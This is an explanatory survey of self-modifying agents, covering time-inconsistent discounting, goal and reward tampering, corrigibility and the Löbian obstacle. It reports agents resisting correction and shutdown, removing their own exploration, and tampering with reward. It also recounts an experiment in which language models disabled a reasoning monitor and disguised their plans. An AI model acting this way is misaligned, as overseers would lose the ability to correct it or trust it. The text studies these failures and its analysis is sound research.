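The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a family of views, associated with Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, on which adopting a plan can make it rational to stick to it, even when the payoffs stay the same and the agent would now prefer something else. A *resolute* planner waits on day 10 because it planned to. Its decision procedure already gives weight to past plans, so it doesn't have to modify itself. A planner that re-optimises every morning would have to modify itself to become resolute.

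### When the weights at different dates agree

Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which ways of discounting avoid reversals. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the planner on day k gives to a reward on day t. The planner's preferences between policies never change with the date, in any environment, if and only if for every day k there is a positive constant α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k · d_0(t) for every day t from k onwards.

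For a planner to agree with its later self, the weights it uses on different days must be proportional over the remaining future. They need not be equal, because multiplying every remaining reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. With exponential discounting at 0.9 a day, the weights on days 10 and 11 are 0.349 and 0.314 when viewed from day 0, and 1 and 0.9 when viewed from day 10, so both grow by a factor of about 2.87. The hyperbolic weights go from 1/11 and 1/12 to 1 and 1/2, which are increases by factors of 11 and 6, so they are not proportional.

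To prove that proportional weights are necessary, we can construct a preference reversal whenever the weights are not proportional. For example, the hyperbolic planner might choose between r units on day 10 and 1 unit on day 11. On day 0 it prefers to wait if r is below 11/12, but on day 10 it prefers to wait only if r is below 1/2, so its preference reverses for any r between those values. The choice between 10 and 15 is the case r = 2/3.

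If the weights depend only on delay, only geometric discounting meets the condition for consistency. Strotz had shown this for continuous time and called it the "harmony case". But geometric weights guarantee consistency only if the discount factor stays the same. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies planners whose factor changes with time. A planner might use a factor of 0.9 a day on day 0 but 0.6 by day 10. It would plan to wait for the 15 and then take the 10, even though its weights are geometric on both days.

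Other discount curves also keep a planner consistent if the weights are fixed to dates. For example, a planner is consistent if it cares equally about every day up to a known retirement date and not at all about later days. It becomes inconsistent if it instead always cares about the next 30 days, because the window moves each day to include a new one. *General time consistent discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives another consistent example, *power discounting*, in which the weight on day t is t^−β, with β greater than 1 and t counted from the start of the planner's life. The planner looks further ahead as it ages, but its discounting never makes it reverse a plan.

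A planner whose discounting is only slightly inconsistent over time loses little. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a naive planner's loss, judged by its initial weights, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at each step and those it uses at the next. Suppose a planner can earn up to 1 unit per step, multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, and looks only 50 steps ahead. It is slightly inconsistent because one more future step comes into view each time it moves forward. Its loss is at most about 0.05, out of a maximum possible total of about 9.

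### Rewriting the discount function

A sophisticated planner that can edit itself has another way to secure the 15. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial agent that starts with the weight 1/(1 + t) on a reward t periods away. It replaces this with

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. If the planner makes the change on day 0, then by day 10 m is 10, and the weights on the two options are 1/11 and 1/12. These are exactly the weights it used on day 0, so the 15 wins again by 1.25 to 0.91. The edit fixes the old curve to the calendar, and the weights now satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition with every α_k equal to 1.

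This edit is a self-modifying action, and by the day-0 weights it is worth 0.34, the same as the lock. *Model-based Utility Functions* proves that an agent will not choose to change its own discounting, but the proof assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't apply here. After the edit, the planner has no reason to change its discounting again.

Switching to geometric weights of 0.9 a day would also secure the 15, but it would serve the day-0 planner less well in other choices. On day 0, the hyperbolic planner prefers 10 units on day 1 to 14 on day 2, because their discounted values are 5 and 4.67, but a geometric successor would wait for the 14.

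On day 1,000, the original planner would wait an extra day only if doing so at least doubled its reward, while the edited planner would wait for a gain of about 0.1%. This is because the edited planner still acts on the preferences of day 0, when days 1,000 and 1,001 were almost equally far away.

The date of the edit also matters. A planner that first got access to its own code on day 10 would fix its day-10 weights and take the 10. By those weights, the edit that gained 0.34 on day 0 loses 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 units. Each day's planner wants to make its own discount curve permanent. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he doubted that any neutral standpoint could settle whose preferences should count.

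Strotz thought that upbringing does something similar to people. He supposed that most children start out overvaluing the near future, and that training makes some of them discount geometrically. Others only learn to behave as if they did, and they occasionally lapse into "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

### Commitment and self-modification

By the definitions used so far, most of this concerns commitment rather than self-modification. A planner that locks away the 10 removes an option, while one that signs a contract to forfeit 3 units if it takes the 10 changes a payoff. The second planner will wait, because 10 − 3 = 7 is less than 7.5. In both cases the planner, like Odysseus at the mast, has not modified itself. Its discounting is unchanged, so on day 10 it would still take the 10 if someone offered it without a penalty.

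But a lock and a patch can be equivalent in the day-0 planner's calculation. Suppose a lock leaves only one action available in some situation, and a patch, as in the model of Demski and colleagues, forces the policy to take that action there. If they cost the same and the environment responds only to what the planner does, every later history has the same probability under both, so any utility function over histories gives them the same value. The previous section's Markov decision process, whose state includes the agent's wiring, doesn't distinguish them at all, because a rewired agent there has fewer options.

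A penalty fits this description if it is large enough that the planner never incurs it, which here means more than 2.5 units on day 10. A lock must be equally strong, because the planner on day 10 would give up as much as 2.5 units to break it, while a planner with edited weights would give up nothing.

The equivalence must also hold in every situation that might arise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the planner learns on day 10 that the 15 will never come. With the lock, it then gets nothing, so the lock's expected value on day 0 is 0.9 × 1.25 ≈ 1.13. With edited weights, it takes the 10 in that case, for an expected value of about 1.22. A lock that opens when the 15 isn't coming would achieve the same value, but someone has to think of that exception on day 0. Strotz gave uncertainty as the reason people don't precommit more often, and Miller and Yampolskiy note that binding a future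 self fails when that self could face too many situations to specify in advance.

Equivalence also fails if others respond to how the planner is built, for instance by predicting its choices. Even a geometric discounter can then have a reason to commit itself.

Some commitments are hard to classify because they take place inside the agent. *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2005) describes people who can leave a spending decision to automatic processes, which are open to temptation, or invoke control processes, which are not. If resolving on day 0 to wait changes which process makes the choice on day 10, the resolution resembles a patch. But if the person's rule was always to use the control process after making a resolution, the resolution is just a memory, and the policy has not changed.

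## Three agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals

With constant discounting, a planner agrees with its later self about when rewards should come, so it has no reason to edit its discount function. It might still be able to edit its goal. Everitt and colleagues found that what it would do with that ability depends on how it calculates value, specifically which goal it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to follow.

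The paper's example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits each move as text and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function is the reward. The designer wants it to find good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

### Actions with two parts

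In the 2016 model, every action is a pair:

a_t = (w_t, π_{t+1})

Here w_t is a *world action*, such as a chess move, and π_{t+1} is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that never modifies itself names its current policy at every step. The pair contains a policy's name rather than the policy because, by the diagonal argument, some policies must lack names. In a second version of the model, the pair is (w_t, u_{t+1}), where u_{t+1} is the agent's next utility function. The agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function.

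Editing the goal can produce any behaviour, just as editing the policy can, because every policy is optimal for some goal. For any given policy, one such goal is the utility function that equals 1 when the agent's latest action is the one that policy would take, and 0 otherwise.

Both versions let the agent make essentially any modification at any time, which is more than a real agent could do. Everitt and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that if an agent with such powers makes no harmful edits, an agent with fewer opportunities should make none either.

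The model also needs an assumption called *modification-independence*. A function is modification-independent if its value depends only on the moves and percepts in a history, and not on the second half of each action. Everitt and colleagues assume this of the agent's utility functions and of its beliefs about what it will observe next. Two chess games with the same moves and replies then have the same utility, even if the agent rewrote itself during one of them. The opponent can respond to a rewrite only by responding to the moves that follow from it.

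For utility functions, the assumption rules out a blanket penalty on self-modification. Some edits are useful, such as one that produces the same choices with less computing time, and it could be hard to write a penalty that spares only those. For beliefs, the assumption works much like a fairness assumption, because the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its code.

### Three ways to value an edit

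Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. For all of them, the value of following a policy π from a history h is the value of the action it picks there, V^π(h) = Q^π(h, π(h)). They differ in how they calculate Q, the value of taking action a after history h:

Hedonistic: Q^π(h, a) = E[ u_{t+1}(hae) + γ · V^π(hae) ]

Ignorant: Q_t^π(h, a) = E[ u_t(hae) + γ · V_t^π(hae) ]

Realistic: Q_t(h, a) = E[ u_t(hae) + γ · V_t^{π_{t+1}}(hae) ]

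The *hedonistic* agent judges each step by the utility function it will have just after that step. The *ignorant* agent judges the whole future by its present function, u_t, but assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, whatever policy it installs. The *realistic* agent also judges the future by u_t, but it expects the policy it installs to choose the next action. (The subscript on V_t means that u_t remains the judge at every later step.)

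Suppose the chess agent's discount factor is 0.9, so that a constant utility of x per step has a discounted total of x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x. Normal play yields 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. Once the agent has set its utility to 1, it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so it plays carelessly and gets 0.1 per step by the original function. It can submit the command to change its utility along with a good move, so that step still yields 0.6.

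| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of setting utility to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | edits |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | declines |

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function and account for the actual effects of its modifications. By this measure, the edit is worth 1.5 to all three agents, so only the realistic agent values it correctly.

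### How the hedonistic and ignorant agents go wrong

Theorem 14 of the 2016 paper generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. A policy that sets utility to 1 at every step reaches this maximum whatever moves it makes, so it is optimal. This holds even if the hedonistic agent predicts its own careless play, because it will assign that play the maximum utility.

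It is less clear what such an agent does next. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it becomes a "survival agent" that cares only about continuing to exist so that it can enjoy its utility, and people could find it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone switches it off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which outcome to expect, but it presumably depends partly on how much utility the new function assigns to a future without the agent.

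An agent may become dangerous before it modifies itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI system that could one day tamper with its own reward. That possibility alone would give the system a reason to preserve itself and to deceive people until it had enough power to tamper safely.

By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent assigns equal value to two policies that always make the same moves but install different successors. This is because π_{t+1} appears on the right-hand side of the agent's formula only as part of the action a, where modification-independence removes its effect. The agent is therefore indifferent to the second half of every action, the choice of successor, as was the rover that could load Perverse.

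An agent can be ignorant in this sense without lacking knowledge. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer could give it an accurate model of self-modification and still have it maximise the ignorant value function.

### Why the realistic agent's later policies stay optimal

Theorem 16 is the strongest of the guarantees described in the first section. If the realistic agent starts with a policy π_1 that is optimal by its original utility function u_1, then at every history h it actually reaches, the policy in force, π_t, satisfies

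Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h))

The proof is by induction over time steps. The claim holds at the first step because the policy in force is π_1 itself.

Now assume that at some later step π_t picks the best available action, (w, π_{t+1}), but that π_{t+1} would choose worse than π_1 after some percept e′. The agent could instead have taken (w, π_1), which makes the same move but reinstalls the original policy. By modification-independence, both actions have the same immediate utility and the same probability of each percept. After every percept π_1 does at least as well as π_{t+1}, and after e′ it does strictly better.

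The model requires the agent to give every percept some probability above zero, so (w, π_1) has the higher expected value. That contradicts the assumption that π_t picked the best action. So π_{t+1} must choose optimally after every percept, and the same argument then applies to the next step. (The proof also has to check that the value of optimal play doesn't depend on past modifications. Otherwise π_1 might no longer be the right standard once the agent had passed through several other policies.)

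In the chess example, a patch might make the agent blunder after a reply that its opponent plays with probability 0.001, lowering the agent's utility from then on by 2 units. Installing the patch would lower the agent's expected utility by 0.9 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0018, which is enough for an optimal agent to refuse it. But a patch that caused blunders only after an opening the agent never plays would not lower expected utility, and neither would the rover's patch for a crater it will never enter.

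This is why the theorem holds only on-policy. The agent can rule out some of its own moves, although it cannot rule out any percept. If an engineer later set up the neglected opening as a test position, the theorem would not guarantee how well the agent played it.

Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since its value function is defined as the expected utility of what will really happen, measured by the original goal. The induction also shows that ties between actions do no harm. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that π_1 is already optimal and that the agent knows what each edit will do, so an agent that can misjudge an edit needs other protection.

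The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the agent's percepts. The chess agent's goal is the reward it receives, and a realistic agent will keep that goal. But if it could alter the chessboard program to send a reward of 1 at every step, doing so would have a value of 10 under that same goal.

### Hibbard's proposition and Omohundro's argument

*Model-based Utility Functions* mainly addresses this second kind of tampering. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, an agent scores by matching a variable that it can predict on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, so it is right 87.5% of the time. If it fed itself false observations, it would lose track of the variable and be right only half the time, so it doesn't tamper with them.

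Hibbard's Proposition 4, described earlier as the weakest kind of guarantee, addresses whether the agent might edit its utility function into one that rewards delusion. Suppose an agent following the optimal self-modifying policy, π*, strictly preferred another policy, π′. Then π′ would have to do better than π* after some percept. But after that percept, π* picks the best available pair of action and successor, and the available pairs include any that π′ would pick, so π′ cannot do better. Switching is never a strict improvement, so by Hibbard's convention the agent never switches. Theorem 16 does not need the convention and applies to every optimal policy, including one that breaks ties at random.

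Both results formalise an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would then work against its original goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added the example of a chess robot that resists anyone who tries to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

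The 2016 theorems show that this argument needs two premises: the agent must foresee how a modification will affect its later choices, and it must judge the result by its present goal. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee these effects and the hedonistic agent doesn't judge by its present goal, so neither protects that goal. Omohundro expects advanced systems to model their own operation, which would satisfy the first premise. Whether a system satisfies the second depends on its design. Omohundro noted in his talk that a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in its register of games won can do so without playing chess.

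He also described three exceptional cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function, and all of them violate modification-independence:

- An agent's utility might depend on what its stored utility function says, for instance on how long that function has the value zero.
- The function might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts would free valuable resources, so the edit would directly change what the agent could do.
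- An agent in a conflict might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and show it to an opponent as a deterrent. This works only because the opponent responds to the edit itself.

Bargains over the goal violate the assumption in the same way. Omohundro suggests that a defeated military system would accept a changed goal to avoid being destroyed. Suppose the chess robot's owner will switch it off with probability q unless it agrees to spend half its time on checkers. Refusing is worth 6(1 − q) and agreeing is worth 3, so the robot agrees if q is above 1/2.

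### Whether it is irrational to abandon a goal

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument for goal preservation. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but they deny that an agent that drops a goal is instrumentally irrational, that is, that it fails to take the means to its own ends.

One of Southan, Ward and Semler's examples, in a critic's simplified version, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. They conclude that she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

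In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that her decision will prevent one. The paper's response is that instrumental rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal, as long as they will no longer have that goal when they fail.

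The disagreement resembles the difference between the realistic and hedonistic value functions. The critic judges Marian's second day by her first-day goal, whereas the paper uses her second-day goal. Another commenter observed that an agent maximising utility by the later standard would immediately give itself very easy goals, as in Theorem 14. Southan replied that the paper claims only that abandoning goals would not be instrumentally irrational, not that agents will do it.

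Theorem 16 doesn't settle whether a rational agent must judge the future by its present goal, because it assumes an agent that does. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right about rationality, designers could still build agents that judge the future this way. Southan agreed in the discussion that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals.

### The price of preserving the goal

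The realistic agent protects its original goal whether or not that goal is the right one, because of the same calculation that stopped it from setting its utility to 1. Suppose the designers gave the chess agent a utility function that rewards capturing pieces, and now want to correct it to reward winning. By the old function, the agent's current play earns 0.6 per step, and its play after the correction would earn 0.2. Accepting the correction is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 and keeping the old goal is worth 6, so the agent would give up to 3.6 units to block the correction.

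An agent is *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid changes that people make through designated channels. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, illustrates why simple penalties and bonuses don't achieve this. A robot on a grid must reach a target, but on the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusals, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests.

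The realistic agent may also stop learning what its designers want. They might start it with a rough utility function and plan to replace that function with better versions as the agent learns more. Every replacement is a loss according to the rough function, so Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

An agent may also remove its own exploration, for a similar reason. Designers often make a learning agent act at random some of the time so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. If the chess agent makes a random move on 5% of steps, and such a move earns 0.1 instead of 0.6, it loses 0.025 a step on average. Removing the random moves from the next step onwards would gain it 0.225. By its own beliefs, the agent already runs every experiment worth running, so the random moves look wasteful. But if those beliefs are badly wrong,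 random moves may be its only way to find out.

An agent can also unintentionally lose its ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes a "utility-learning tension" in agents that accept any edit they can prove will raise their immediate utility. An edit might help the agent fit the data it already has, but widen its range of possible models so much that it can no longer generalise reliably from new data. A realistic agent would at least count that future loss if it foresaw it.

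### Ignoring future changes on purpose

The ignorant agent has no incentive to resist correction, because it would value the chess agent's future at 6 whether or not the designers changed its goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) deliberately designed agents this way in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

They use a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

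R_t = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, so θ_diamond should be 1 and θ_rock should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If it steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on other tiles to switch the numbers itself.

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the rewards it will actually receive, using whatever reward function is in force at the time. It sets both numbers to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The other two designs judge the future by the present reward function. One, like the realistic agent, accounts for how a changed function would alter its later actions, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other plans as if it will control all its later actions and keep using its present reward function, so it sets off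 to gather rocks but doesn't try to avoid the user. After the user corrects it, it gathers diamonds.

In this later paper, Everitt and colleagues replace modification-independence with separate conditions. The reward function must be *private*, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and *state-based*, so that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. Under these conditions, an agent that ignores future changes has nothing to gain by influencing its reward function. For the realistic design, they also require that the reward function carry no information about what will happen in the world. Even then, they can't rule out that the agent has reason to influence its reward function in order to preserve it, though they can rule out any other reason.

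The ignoring agent gives up dynamic consistency. If the user's correction arrives only after the agent has spent four steps pushing rocks into the goal area, the agent may spend four more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. It no longer judges its first plan, to keep gathering rocks, to be the best one. In this it behaves like the naive planner in the previous section. The realistic agent corresponds to the sophisticated planner, and it wants to lock its own goal.

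The ignoring agent meets the definition of reflective consistency, but for a poor reason. Its forecasts leave out what changing its decision procedure would do, so it never prefers to change it.

Because of that omission, the agent also has no more incentive to stop a hardware fault or an intruder from altering its reward function than to stop the user from doing so. It won't go out of its way to be corrected either. In the grid world, it meets the user because the user stands on its route. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

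Some existing algorithms may already differ in whether they account for later changes to the agent's policy. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best-looking action will follow it, so it tends to ignore these changes. SARSA, a related algorithm, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, so some versions may learn to take them into account.

### Treating corrections as evidence

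Another approach keeps the agent's goal fixed but leaves the agent uncertain about what the goal requires. Everitt and colleagues describe a *direct learning* agent, which aims to satisfy the reward function the user intends and treats the user's corrections as evidence about that function. In the grid world, it visits the user as soon as possible to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds. Corrections change only its evidence, so it can plan for them in advance without giving up dynamic consistency.

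But it may value the information too much, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Its designers must also give it a rule for what each correction reveals about the user's intentions. If that rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept.

They therefore suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn about its goal from evidence but ignore the possibility of future changes to the learning process. It would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing a learning process that had started to cause trouble.

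### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson proposes a different way to make an agent accept updates. The designers let the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to press buttons or disable channels. They then reward each action according to the value it would have had, under the original goal, if the agent had refused all updates. The agent also receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting an update.

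To put numbers on the shutdown example, suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, that the detour to the button costs 1, and that a robot which goes straight to the target has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request. With δ = 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
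| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed goal favours going straight to the target and accepting any request. Its discount factor is 0, so the agent cares only about the reward for its current action, although that reward is a forecast of long-run value. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that edits its goal cannot raise that reward.

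Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation. The proof requires that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. The performance result also requires that two agents taking the same action bring about the same outcomes even if their goals differ, a condition much like modification-independence. Like the ignoring agent, this agent acts on a forecast that leaves out the updates it will accept.

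Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to do this. When the instructions gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

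The models still exploited the tests in 92% of cases. The transformation is meant to make an agent accept correction, not to improve its goal before then. Hudson warns that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update.

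## An agent that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is good

The realistic agent in the previous section turns down bad edits because, by assumption, it knows what every edit will do. A real program would have to work this out, and the strictest way to do so is by mathematical proof. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out that an agent relying on proofs has trouble approving a successor that works the same way.

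### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The machine can overwrite both. Its proofs start from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- the range of environments the machine might be in
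- arithmetic and probability
- the machine's initial software
- its utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life

A program that contains a complete description of itself may sound circular, but programmers can write programs that print their own source code.

The searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives each one time in proportion to a starting probability P. In phase i, it runs every program whose P is at least 2^−i for 2^i · P steps. A program with a P of 1/8 gets its first step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. A program with a P of 1/1,024 gets its first step in phase 10. If the second program finds the proof, the whole search takes up to about 4,000 times as long as running that program alone. The machine may later reduce this waste by rewriting the searcher.

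The proof-writing programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what part of the memory currently holds, so they can't slip in an invalid step. They also write candidate rewrites. The machine carries out a rewrite only when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a *target theorem*:

u(state at time t₁, switch on) > u(state at time t₁, switch off)

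Here "on" means running the rewrite and "off" means leaving the software as it is. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If there isn't enough time left before t₁, the machine doesn't switch.

### Switching now or searching on

Some target theorems have short proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's first learning algorithm is a time-limited version of AIXI, which has a very long set-up phase, and the best action in the environment is always to press a lever. Suppose the machine will run for 1,000,000 steps, each press earns 1, and the set-up phase lasts until step 400,000. A rewrite that starts pressing at step 1,000 earns 999,000. If the machine leaves its software alone, it earns 600,000, or more if the searcher finds another rewrite in the meantime. Nothing can earn more than 1 a step, and any later rewrite would start pressing later, so switching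 now is better than waiting, whatever the searcher would have found.

Every target theorem compares starting a rewrite now with waiting. The search continues while the switch is off, so the value of waiting includes the value of all the rewrites the searcher would find later. Suppose one rewrite would gain 3 units but delete the searcher, which would otherwise soon find a rewrite that gains 5. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. According to Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem*, if the axioms are consistent, starting any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

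"Globally optimal" here is relative to the axioms, the initial searcher and the available resources. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself or that it will do well. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove is one. It also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem at all, in which case it keeps its initial software, however poor. He replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much about it either. (They can still test a rewrite, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues do in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* with programs that edit their own code.)

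Consistent axioms can also be wrong. If a rover's axioms included the false claim that dust never causes it to lose samples, the rover could prove that it should load the Reckless patch.

Schmidhuber allows the machine to change even its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. The realistic agent judges edits the same way. He argues that later rewrites can't undo the benefits of the first, because a proof that the first is useful must already account for every later rewrite it leads to. Accounting for them is easy in the lever example, since the new program can just press the lever and never rewrite itself again. It is much harder if the new program will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs.

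### A successor that also relies on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study this problem in a simpler agent. Roughly, the agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. Suppose this agent, the parent, is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory but runs on a faster computer.

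A faster successor is useful largely because it will find plans that the parent can't, so the parent can't check all the successor's actions in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt the *Vingean principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As Demski and colleagues explain it, a tiling result must allow for a parent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The parent has to rely on more abstract facts about how the successor chooses.

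The parent does know one such fact, and would like to reason from it as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. So for any action it takes, T proves that the action is safe.
3. So any action it takes is safe.

If T is consistent, the parent can't prove that the step from 2 to 3 is valid for every action, even though the parent relies on T for everything it does itself.

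### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". The parent needs statements of the form □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The argument uses a self-referential sentence, L, constructed so that T proves L to be equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L says "if T proves me, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

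1. T proves that if L is provable, so is □L → φ, since this is what L says.
2. T proves that if L is provable, so is □L, because T can check a proof and confirm that it is one.
3. Putting these together, T proves that if L is provable, so is φ.
4. By the assumption, T can go from "φ is provable" to φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. But that is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
6. T can confirm the proof it has just given, so it proves □L.
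7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

Let φ be "driving off the cliff is safe", and suppose that T can prove φ false. If T also proved □φ → φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove φ, and so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every action.

When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the statement □φ → φ means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states as the result that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency.

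The parent can still prove □φ → φ for actions that T already proves safe, but it could have approved those actions without trusting its successor. The Vingean principle requires it to trust proofs it hasn't seen, and it can't justify that trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. It doesn't imply that the successor is dangerous, because T may be entirely reliable. A person who believes T is reliable can conclude that the successor is safe, but the parent can't reach that conclusion using T alone.

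The Gödel machine can run into the same difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worthwhile. If the machine uses the saved time to earn rewards and makes the same later rewrites at the same times, any doubts about those rewrites apply equally with or without the change, so it doesn't have to resolve them. But if the benefit is that later rewrites happen sooner, the machine has to show that they will be good, and the only information it has about them in advance is that it will have proved target theorems for them.

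### Ten rewrites and ten levels

A parent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic together with a description of the rover and its surroundings. T₁ adds the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can take the missing step for a successor that uses T₀, because the step is one of its axioms, but not for a successor that uses T₁.

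| Rewrites so far | Theory in use | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T₁₀ | one using T₉ |
| 1 | T₉ | one using T₈ |
| 9 | T₁ | one using T₀ |
| 10 | T₀ | none in this sequence |

After ten rewrites the rover can still prove that particular actions are safe, but it can't approve another successor that will act on proofs of its own. Each rewrite reduced what the rover could prove, even if it also made its computer faster. If the agent has to approve its own continued operation in the same way, it uses up levels even when it changes nothing.

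Starting with more levels only delays the point at which no further rewrites can be approved. An agent using T_ω, a theory that includes the axioms of every numbered theory, could approve a successor that uses any numbered theory, but it would have to pick one. If it picked T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, its successors would have a million rewrites left.

### Repairs that stay within logic

The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle isn't real, because an agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, even though it can't prove this. The post calls this belief "metalogical" and says it extends to proofs in the same logic from any source, including another agent. A commenter objects that the same impossibility proofs still hold, and the sequence of theories shows why they might. If the agent uses T₀ and takes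 the soundness of T₀ as a premise when it judges successors, it in effect reasons in T₁. A successor with the same belief also reasons in T₁, and the agent has no grounds yet for trusting T₁.

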